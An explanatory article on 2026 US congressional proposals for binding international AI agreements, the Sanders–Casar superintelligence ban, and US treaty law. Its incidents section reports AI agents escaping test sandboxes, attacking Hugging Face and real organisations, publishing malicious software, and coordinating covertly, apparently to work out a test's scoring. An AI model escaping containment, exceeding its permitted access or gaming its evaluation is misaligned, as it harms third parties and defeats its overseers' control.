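# Proposals in the US Congress for binding international agreements on advanced AI

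## The proposals and the events of 2026 that prompted them

In 2026, members of the US Congress began proposing that the United States seek international agreements to limit the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a permanent ban on "superintelligence" in the United States and, by international agreement, everywhere else. Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California want the administration to negotiate binding safety rules with China. Other members have written to the President or his cabinet asking them to start talks. Most of this happened within a few weeks of September 2026, after a summer in which AI companies admitted that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

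### Advanced AI, superintelligence and loss of control

"Advanced AI", or "frontier AI", means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Because those systems keep changing, legislators need a fixed threshold, and many bills base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This number is written as a power of ten (10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros). Many of these systems now work as agents. A user gives an agent a goal and some tools, such as a command line, and it carries out a long series of steps without further instruction.

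Superintelligence is a hypothetical further stage. Sanders and Casar define it as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). The term has become confusing because President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that US documents would from then on use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". When Trump promises to encourage super intelligence, he seems to mean AI in general.

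The fear of losing control starts from the fact that developers train these systems rather than write their behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully predict what a system will do. The sponsors point out that the heads of the major companies concede this. A system that plans well enough and has access to enough computers might then get around its restrictions or defeat an attempt to switch it off. Casar also raises the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors without human input, because people would have less and less opportunity to check each new version. In his Guardian op-ed *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, Sanders described "a very real fear" that such a system could replace humans in controlling the planet.

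Many legislators who want an agreement worry at least as much about misuse, where the AI does what a malicious person asks, as about AI escaping human control. The House Democrats who wrote to the administration in September gave the examples of a deadly pathogen and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and argued that people can misuse a model far from the country that trained it. Many people doubt the predictions of catastrophe altogether. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes the objection that talk of apocalypse hypes the industry and distracts from the smaller-scale harm AI does.

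The proposals seek international agreements partly because AI companies have given competition as their reason for not slowing down alone. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collected statements to this effect when Sanders proposed a halt to data-center building in March. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. An international agreement could meet that condition if each side could tell whether the other was complying.

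### The incidents of the summer

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills inside an isolated environment. The agents found a way out to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. MeriTalk (2026), a trade publication on government technology, reported that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents had also got into four other publicly available services.

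METR, a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. Axios described the agents as looking for the answers to their assignment, whereas METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring program operated. In both accounts the attack arose from the test itself, and METR's explanation does not require the agents to have had any larger aim.

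The sponsors of the superintelligence ban relied heavily on this episode. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quotes several of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective", and criticises OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach. By the dates above, OpenAI discovered it nine days after the attack began. The sponsors may be counting from the agents' first unauthorised contact with the internet, but they do not explain the figure.

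On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. MeriTalk reported that the models reached the internet from test environments run by outside contractors. Meta then acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

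Sanders and Casar describe all of these as AI "escaping human control". That fits the OpenAI case best, because OpenAI's agents got past a barrier. Anthropic and Meta had, by their own accounts, set up their tests wrongly, so that a model told to practise hacking could reach real targets. Although a sceptic could call the Anthropic and Meta cases ordinary engineering failures, they are still awkward for the companies, because the models went on to attack real organisations and the companies were responsible for the barriers that failed. None of the cases involved anything like superintelligence. The sponsors are extrapolating when they argue that developers who cannot contain today's agents in a test have little claim to be able to contain much stronger ones.

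Sanders and Casar also present their bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own commitments. Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would halt development of systems they could not operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, quit on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, and within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report, treats Coxon's resignation as the event that caused the alarm in Congress. The resignation cannot have prompted the Sanders–Casar bill, which Sanders and Casar had announced on 3 September,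 the day OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model.

### Earlier calls in Congress, 2023 to 2025

The idea of an international body for AI reached Congress well before 2026. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus both favoured some form of global oversight. Altman conceded that the idea sounded naive, but cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent.

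In November 2023 the State Department reported that 45 countries were working with the United States on a political declaration about the responsible military use of AI. China had not joined. The Washington Times (2023), covering the declaration, also quoted Senator Ed Markey, who wanted laws requiring the successors of people who "just gave their word" to keep to past policy. The 2026 proposals face the same difficulty, because a new government may not keep the promises its predecessor made to other governments.

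In 2024, Senator Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act with members of both parties. Among other things, it would have had US agencies form a coalition with like-minded countries on AI standards. Her committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2025, the main fight over AI in Congress was about a domestic proposal to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out.

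Earlier interest in international rules had focused on allies, standards and voluntary declarations. In 2026 some members of Congress started asking for binding commitments from China.

### The proposals in order

The list below begins in the spring of 2026 and includes the diplomatic events around which members of Congress timed their requests.

- 25 March: Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt AI data centers in the United States until national safeguards exist, and ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without safeguards of their own. This would put pressure on other governments without negotiating with them.
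- 14 May: At a summit in Beijing, US and Chinese delegations discussed AI "guardrails". Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported plans for a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models.
- July and August: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed the intrusions.
- 3 September: Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence bill. MeriTalk reported it as introduced that day, but the sponsors' own release calls it "forthcoming", and Axios noted that they had not yet published the text.
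- 14 September: House Democrats were circulating a letter by Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona. In it, as Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported, she urged Trump to lead an international effort to set a global framework for AI.
- 18 September: Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asking for a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety.
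- 20 September: Bessent revealed that the administration was proposing to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Viviani (2026), in *US pitches new AI alert system to China*, reported.
- 23 September: Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, numbered S. 5493 in the Senate.
- 23 September: Seventeen Democratic senators wrote to Trump, asking him to negotiate a formal agreement with China.
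- 23 September: IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported the Liccardo–Kiley proposal for binding, verifiable safeguards and a crisis hotline.
- 24 and 25 September: Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. The US side then announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).
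- 3 November: The midterm elections, for every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate.
- November: The annual leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, to which both the United States and China belong, in Shenzhen.

The proposals clustered around 23 September partly because the White House had planned a summit for the next day. The senators mention the summit in their letter, and the House Democrats had asked Rubio and Bessent to raise AI safety there. The domestic calendar also mattered, because when Congress returned on 14 September the House had four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) describes a group of House Democrats asking Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. Johnson had already warned that emergency legislation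 would make the United States lose the race to China.

The sponsors also had little prospect of a quick vote. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times, gave the Sanders–Casar bill "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder measures. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

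### A bill, a resolution and a letter

These proposals take different legal forms. A bill becomes law if both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it or lets it stand, or if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Until then it binds nobody. If S. 5493 were enacted, its clauses would differ in force. Its ban on building superintelligence carries prison terms of up to 20 years, while its international part declares it to be US policy to pursue agreements. Such a clause, known as a statement of policy, usually gives no court or agency a way to make the President act on it.

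Congress uses three kinds of resolution. A joint resolution follows the same path as a bill and has the same force. A concurrent resolution must pass both chambers but does not go to the President, and a simple resolution must pass only one chamber. In foreign affairs, members mostly use concurrent and simple resolutions to put the opinion of one or both chambers on record. None of the proposals listed above is a resolution.

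A letter requires no vote or committee, but it speaks only for the people who sign it and has no legal effect, so the President can ignore it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (2026), the senators' letter asked for a formal agreement and technological means of verifying it. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, which is a more specific request to China than anything in the Sanders–Casar policy clause. Members can also write a letter in days and address it to the officials who are about to meet the other side. Casar signed the House letter of 18 September and introduced the bill with Sanders five days later.

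## What makes an international agreement binding on the United States

The senators who wrote to Trump in September wanted a formal agreement with China, and Liccardo and Kiley want binding safeguards. Either could take several forms under American law, which differ in who has to approve them, whether a court will enforce them and how easily the next President can withdraw.

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, but in American constitutional law the word covers only agreements that go to the Senate under Article II of the Constitution. Members of Congress usually mean the American sense, so an agreement they say isn't a treaty may still bind the United States under international law.

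### Four forms of agreement

The executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty, and the Senate then votes on it. If two-thirds of the senators present consent, the President may ratify the treaty, which commits the country. The House has no vote. With all 100 senators present, 34 can block a treaty. According to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a legal guide written for Congress, the Senate can also attach conditions that the President must accept in order to ratify. Senators considering an AI treaty might, for example, require the President to certify first that American agencies could detect Chinese violations. Ratification can take decades, as it did for the 1948 Genocide Convention, which the United States ratified in 1988.

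A congressional-executive agreement goes through both chambers as ordinary legislation and needs only a majority in each, although most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Congress can approve an agreement after the President has signed it, as it did with the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada in 2020. It can also authorise agreements in advance, as it did in the CLOUD Act of 2018 for agreements on sharing data with foreign governments.

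Legal scholars disagree about how far this form can replace the treaty. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove regard it as a complete alternative, while Laurence Tribe has argued that significant agreements must go to the Senate. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on the question. Opponents challenged the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) because the Senate had not approved it as a treaty, but a federal appeals court held in 2001 that the choice of form was a political question, which judges leave to the elected branches.

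In a sole executive agreement, the President commits the country on his own constitutional authority, without a vote in Congress. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War took this form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has recently relied on the President's powers alone for a security agreement with Ukraine, among others. The limits of this authority are unclear, because the Constitution does not mention executive agreements and the Supreme Court has dealt with them mostly in disputes over financial claims between countries. A President can also base an executive agreement on an earlier treaty, if that treaty allows it. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90 percent of US international agreements.

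A political commitment is a promise that governments do not intend to be legally binding. The usual example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises about borders, human rights and economic cooperation. A government that breaks such a promise can lose trust and face retaliation, but breaking the promise does not itself violate international law.

| Form | Who must consent in the United States | Binding in international law? | Enforceable in US courts without further legislation? | How a President can leave |
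|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | President, plus two-thirds of senators present | Yes | Only its "self-executing" provisions | Recent Presidents have left alone; the Supreme Court has not settled whether they may |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President, plus a majority of both chambers through ordinary law | Yes | Only its self-executing provisions | Alone, in the executive branch's view, unless the authorising law restricts it; some scholars dispute this for trade |
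| Sole executive agreement | President alone | Yes | Sometimes, but it usually yields to federal law on matters within Congress's powers | Alone |
| Political commitment | President alone, though Congress has contested how far this goes | No | No | Alone, at any time |

### Enforcement against an AI company

A binding agreement creates a duty between governments. Whether an American judge would apply it to an American company depends on whether the relevant provision is self-executing, meaning that it takes effect as domestic law without an act of Congress. To decide this, courts look at the wording of the agreement and any condition the Senate attached. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the President could not order a state court to comply with a treaty obligation that was not self-executing, because only Congress could turn that obligation into domestic law.

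Lower courts have indicated that a treaty cannot create criminal liability, spend public money or raise taxes without legislation. This matters for AI because private companies build the systems that the proposals would restrict. Under that view, even a treaty banning superintelligence that won 67 votes in the Senate could not by itself send anyone to prison for building it. The Sanders–Casar bill would set prison terms in domestic law, and a treaty would need a similar statute to do so. If Congress failed to pass one, the United States could be obliged to China to pause development while its own companies remained free to continue, unless an existing law let the government stop them.

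The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty and the law that implements it fit together. After the Senate approved the convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that made it a crime for private persons to use chemical weapons. Prosecutors later charged a woman under that law for spreading toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor thumb burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court read the law narrowly and ruled for the defendant, presuming that Congress had not meant to take over ordinary local crime from the states. Drafters of an AI law would face a similar problem of scope, since a ban aimed at a few large developers could also cover university researchers if its definitions were loose.

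Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law, because American courts apply whichever came later when a federal law and a self-executing treaty conflict. The United States would still be in breach of its obligation to the other party, but international law leaves much of the enforcement to the parties. The Supreme Court said in 1884 that a treaty depends for its enforcement on "the interest and the honor of the governments which are parties to it".

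### How Presidents leave agreements

The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. In 1798 Congress declared by statute that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. During the 19th century Congress and the President generally shared the decision, and in the 20th it became normal for the President to withdraw alone. When President Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he had the power to end the treaty. A federal court likewise dismissed a suit by 32 members of Congress over President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

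Congress had required 120 days' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that this requirement was unconstitutional because leaving a treaty was the President's decision alone. The office's opinions bind the executive branch but not the courts.

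In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took a softer line on congressional-executive agreements than it took on treaties two years later. It reasoned that a President could leave NAFTA without asking Congress because the law approving NAFTA did not restrict withdrawal, which implies that such a restriction might have bound the President. When the first Trump administration gave notice in 2020 that it was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO), it observed the one-year waiting period in the 1948 law under which the United States had joined. President Joe Biden cancelled the notice before the year was up.

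By the executive branch's own reasoning, an AI agreement that Congress approved by ordinary law, with a waiting period for withdrawal, might be harder for a President to abandon than a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate. No court has tested this, and a future administration could extend the 2020 argument to cover both forms. This is still one of the few ways Congress might address the concern Markey raised in 2023 about presidents who do not feel bound by their predecessors' commitments.

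### What Congress can do to start a negotiation

Congress cannot negotiate with China. The Constitution requires the Senate's "advice" on treaties as well as its consent. In August 1789, President George Washington went to the Senate chamber to ask for advice about treaties with the Southern Indians. Observers reported that he found this so frustrating that he vowed never to do it again. Later Presidents have generally negotiated first and asked for consent afterwards.

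In *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), and again in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court described the negotiation of treaties as the President's power alone. An administration that did not want to negotiate over AI would cite these cases against any law ordering the President to do so. The executive branch also claims exclusive authority over all diplomatic relations. The Court has declined to rule on this wider claim, and legal scholars such as Jean Galbraith think the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has overstated the President's power over diplomacy.

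Congress has had more success ordering a President to end an agreement than to begin talks. In 1986 it overrode President Ronald Reagan's veto to instruct the Secretary of State to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied. An order to begin talks is harder to enforce, because a reluctant President could send a junior official to one meeting and claim to have obeyed. Congress also cannot make the Chinese government accept an agreement.

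Most members therefore use weaker measures, such as a statement of policy or a "sense of Congress" clause. A federal appeals court held in 2007 that "sense of Congress" provisions create no enforceable law. A 1969 Senate resolution that national commitments should need the approval of both branches had no legal effect either. Later proposals to bar Presidents from making significant military commitments on their own also failed.

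Congress also has control through funding, because the executive branch cannot run an inspection agency or buy monitoring equipment without an appropriation. Congress can refuse to fund an agreement it dislikes, or pay for preparatory work on one it wants, such as research into how to check compliance, before talks begin. Existing law authorises the Secretary of State to plan for "inspections and control systems" that may become part of American arms control.

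Advance approval is probably the strongest encouragement Congress can give the President. Congress used it as early as 1792, when it authorised the Postmaster General to make arrangements with foreign postmasters, and a tariff law of 1897 authorised commercial agreements. For AI, Congress could authorise the President to conclude an agreement that meets stated conditions, such as a compute threshold that applies equally to the United States and China and some form of inspection. He could then tell Xi that Congress had already accepted the terms, although he would remain free not to use the authority.

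Congress can also give itself a say over an agreement after it is negotiated. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 required the executive branch to notify Congress of any nuclear commitment with Iran, binding or not, so that Congress could quickly consider whether to disapprove it. In other cases, Congress has prohibited the President from joining certain types of agreement without approval by the Senate or by statute.

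### Whether a limit on AI is a limit on arms

Congress has already decided that the President may not act alone in one area, arms limitation. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 (current text in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*) forbids any action under that act "or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner", unless the President acts through an Article II treaty or Congress authorises the limit by further legislation. The condition about military significance dates from 1994. Before then, the rule covered any obligation to disarm or to reduce or limit forces or armaments, however small.

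The United States signed two agreements with the Soviet Union on 26 May 1972, and each took a different one of the two permitted routes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, went to the Senate as a treaty. The SALT I Interim Agreement, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, became a congressional-executive agreement after both chambers approved it by law. The two governments meant the Interim Agreement to last five years while they negotiated a permanent one.

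Supporters of an AI pause could find SALT I encouraging, since it shows that Congress can approve limits on the most powerful weapons of the day without two-thirds of the Senate. But it is an awkward precedent for a permanent ban because it was a stopgap. The Senate has also tried to close this route. When it consented in the 1990s to the treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as Article II treaties. The statute still allows approval by ordinary legislation, so a future Congress could approve an AI agreement that way, but senators who opposed it could cite those declarations.

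Whether the rule on arms limits covers an AI agreement depends on what the agreement restricts. The section does not define "armaments". A pause on training commercial models above a set amount of compute would apply to companies such as OpenAI, and people do not ordinarily call a general-purpose model a weapon. A neighbouring section, on information for arms control policy, lists "armaments" separately from other programs involving "technology with potential military application". A lawyer could therefore argue that Congress knew how to refer to technology with both civilian and military uses and left it out of the rule.

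The opposite argument is that the strongest models are useful for breaking into computers, as the summer's incidents showed, and that armed forces will want them for this. An agreement that also stopped the Defense Department from building or buying stronger models would directly limit the military, and that limit would be hard to call insignificant. A pause that exempted the military would be more likely to escape the rule, but China would have an obvious reason to reject it. Terms that reassure the other side about military use also make an agreement more likely to count as arms control under American law.

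The rule also has gaps. A political commitment creates no legal obligation, so the rule probably does not cover it. And because the rule covers actions taken under "this chapter or any other Act", a President might claim that it does not cover an agreement he made solely on his constitutional authority. That claim would be weak if Congress objected. Under a test from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in a 1952 case, which the Supreme Court has sometimes used, presidential power is at its lowest when the President acts against the expressed will of Congress.

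The same classification affects the scholarly dispute over which agreements must be treaties. John Yoo has argued that arms control agreements must be, whereas Congress may approve agreements on international commerce by ordinary law because the Constitution gives it power over that subject. On his view, the form required for an agreement about AI models would depend on whether it is mainly about weapons or mainly about an industry. The classification would also affect who leads the talks. The Secretary of State has primary responsibility for arms control negotiations, under the President's direction, yet in the autumn of 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent announced much of what the administration was discussing with China.

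### How senators treat the choice of form

The State Department uses eight factors to decide whether an agreement should be a treaty. They include how far its commitments or risks affect the nation as a whole, whether it affects state laws, whether it needs legislation to take effect, how the United States has handled similar agreements, how long it will last and which form Congress prefers. A binding AI pause would have large national consequences and would probably need legislation, while a short duration would favour an executive agreement. The administration has wide discretion in applying the factors, because Congress's preference is only one of them and the courts are unlikely to intervene.

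Some senators have responded with bills that would require the President to seek the Senate's consent for certain agreements. Senator Ron Johnson, Republican of Wisconsin, introduced S. 1983 in June 2025. According to the bill-tracking site congress.wiki, it would require the President to submit any pandemic agreement negotiated through the WHO to the Senate as a treaty before the United States could accept it. In January 2026 another senator introduced S. 3713, which would require the Senate's consent for "entry or reentry into any international climate agreement", according to Congress Docket's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026). Both bills went to the Foreign Relations Committee. By April the climate bill had 23 cosponsors, all Republicans, according to AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026).

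The background to the climate bill is the Paris Agreement, which President Barack Obama joined as an executive agreement. His administration had defended such decisions partly on a newer theory, associated with the legal scholar Harold Koh among others. Under this theory, a President may make a binding agreement without specific authority if he already has the domestic power to carry it out, no law has to change, and Congress has not objected. Critics replied that every binding agreement must rest on the Constitution, a treaty, or an act of Congress.

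The senators behind these bills appear to want the two-thirds vote mainly because the agreements they dislike would not get it. They could also demand 67 votes for an AI agreement, whatever the legal merits, if it set up an international inspectorate, which would resemble the bodies that Johnson's supporters distrust. Two bills are too little evidence to conclude that they would. Johnson's bill and the AI proposals both reflect concern about China, and a senator who wants to be hard on Beijing might favour a treaty with inspections over a promise that nobody could check.

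### What the administration has to tell Congress

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because members suspected that Presidents were making international commitments without telling them. The act originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of every executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect. Congress amended it in 2022 to require monthly reports to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees, covering agreements signed but not yet in effect. The Secretary must also explain the legal authority for each agreement, and the State Department must publish most texts within 120 days after they take effect.

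The amendments also extended the reporting duty to "qualifying non-binding instruments", which are political commitments that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has cited only the President's Article II authority for every such instrument it has reported. The reported instruments include a memorandum with Iran signed in June 2026 and a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

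Several exceptions matter for AI. The definition excludes commitments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so Congress might never receive an understanding about military AI under this act. The act requires the government to write down binding oral agreements, but does not clearly require this for non-binding ones. Under the State Department's rules in *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the department will usually not send Congress the general outcomes of a meeting between senior officials if it publishes them within 30 days.

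An otherwise exempt non-binding instrument must be reported to Congress if the chair or senior minority-party member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the Secretary of State about it, unless the military and intelligence exclusion applies. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee wrote such a letter in April 2025 to obtain the administration's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining people removed from the United States.

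Compliance has been patchy. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, made seven recommendations, including that the department report more promptly and completely. The publisher of the legal site Lawfare is suing over late and missing texts, and on 31 August a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. Even full compliance would give Congress information but not a vote. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged this when it called the act "only the starting point" in its report on the amendments, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2022).

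### A joint statement that pledges a pause

If Trump and Xi issued a joint statement pledging to pause development of the most powerful AI systems, the State Department would judge whether it was a binding agreement mainly by whether both governments intended to be legally bound. Its lawyers would also consider whether the subject was significant, whether there were at least two parties, and whether the promises were specific enough to judge performance. The statement's title would not decide the question, and a lack of signatures or a date of entry into force would count only as evidence that the governments did not intend to be bound.

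The actual US-China understandings of 2026 look like political commitments on this test. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments issued separate statements after the September summit. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), gave the purpose of the new dialogue as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". It called for the next exchange by November 2026, but a government can hardly break a promise to exchange views. The fact sheet also did not specify which incidents either side would have to report through the new channel.

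In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced on television that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report, he refers first to "any military decisions" but later only to a "major military operation". Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Case-Zablocki Act requires a written version of this oral understanding if it is binding, but Congress may have no right to see one if it is not.

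A pause could take the same form. "The two sides will pause development of the most dangerous systems" sets no threshold, length or starting date, and the State Department would normally treat language that general as a sign that the parties did not intend to be bound. But Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter contain very general undertakings that do create obligations, because the parties intended them to. Mulligan reads the department's rules as presuming that an agreement is binding unless it provides otherwise, so careful drafters who wanted only a political pledge would say so in the text.

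Suppose the statement committed each country to prevent any training run above 10^26 operations for 12 months from a fixed date, and both leaders signed it and wrote that they intended to be bound. It would be a binding agreement, even if the White House published it as a press release. If neither chamber voted on it, it would be a sole executive agreement. The State Department would have to send Congress the text and its legal justification, and opponents would argue that Trump had exceeded his powers. Koh's theory would be of little help to him, because a pause that bound private companies would probably require a change in the law.

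Suppose Trump signed an agreement with Xi to limit the size of AI models, without Congress's approval. He could ask American developers to comply, or use whatever powers existing statutes gave him, but he could not make it a crime to train a model over the limit. A company that refused to comply could point out that Congress regulates foreign commerce and had not authorised the limit. The agreement would bind the United States under international law, but Trump might be unable to make American companies follow it, and his successor could withdraw from it.

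## The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, with a House version reported as H.R. 10538) would subject American developers to criminal law whether or not other countries agreed to a ban, and would make it US policy to seek a ban everywhere else. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) describes the bill as still in committee.

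The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and some dangerous capabilities short of it. It would also stop companies from developing models as large as today's leading ones until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had opened and written rules. After that, companies would need the department's permission to develop such models.

### Sanders's earlier steps

Sanders first sought to restrict data centers and chips. His data-center bill of 25 March, S. 4214, went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill does not limit the models themselves, so a developer could still use all its existing data centers for one enormous training run, which the September bill would forbid.

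S. 4214 would also block exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The threat would probably put the most pressure on allies that buy many American chips. China would have less to lose because the US already restricts exports of the best chips to China.

In March, Sanders based his case partly on job losses. The findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) begin with Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs and Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In June, Sanders proposed a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

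In April, Sanders held a panel with Chinese scientists, which a senator can do without authority to negotiate. By the time he introduced the superintelligence bill, he was telling reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

### What counts as superintelligence

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that meets either of two tests. The first is whether it exceeds human performance in most domains. The second, which Stan (2026) describes from the bill's text in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, is whether it can both plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

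The first test was broader when Sanders and Casar announced the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, a system has to exceed human performance in most domains. The phrase about easily modified systems appears neither in that release nor in press accounts of the introduced bill.

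The second test changed less. In the first summary, "undermining" the US government was enough, while the later release refers only to overthrowing it. An AI that successfully interfered in an election might undermine a government without coming close to overthrowing it.

Sanders and Casar did not explain these changes in their release, but replacing "match" with "exceed" considerably narrows the ban. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), superintelligence generally means AI beyond "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a theoretical system that could equal human reasoning. A ban on systems that match people across a broad range of tasks is therefore close to a ban on AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors published their first summary, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as AGI, Axios reported.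 If he was right, the "match" wording would have made Astra illegal to develop or deploy, and the new department would have supervised its destruction.

Whether Astra met that wording depends on which humans it has to match. The strongest systems of late 2026 would beat an ordinary adult on most written questions in law, medicine, mathematics, programming and translation. They would probably fall short of the best specialist in each field on a project lasting several weeks. "A broad range" is also a weaker requirement than "most", since a model could match people in 20 fields while lagging in 50 others. So the September summary arguably covered the leading models already, at least if the comparison is with an ordinary adult.

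The wording as introduced probably excludes them, but only narrowly. According to Stan, the bill's phrase is most domains "or tasks", and it is much easier to count tasks in a model's favour than whole domains. If office work were divided into thousands of small tasks, a model might be ahead on most of them even if it could not do any of the jobs from start to finish.

An unclear definition matters more in this bill than in an ordinary regulatory law because people could go to prison for violating it. Federal courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not give fair notice of what it forbids. A defendant would ask which tests, people and domains the government had used, and whether the company could have known the answer before it trained the model. The Department of Artificial Intelligence could meet this objection by publishing a fixed set of tests in advance. Developers would then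 know the limit, but they could also train a model to stay just below it.

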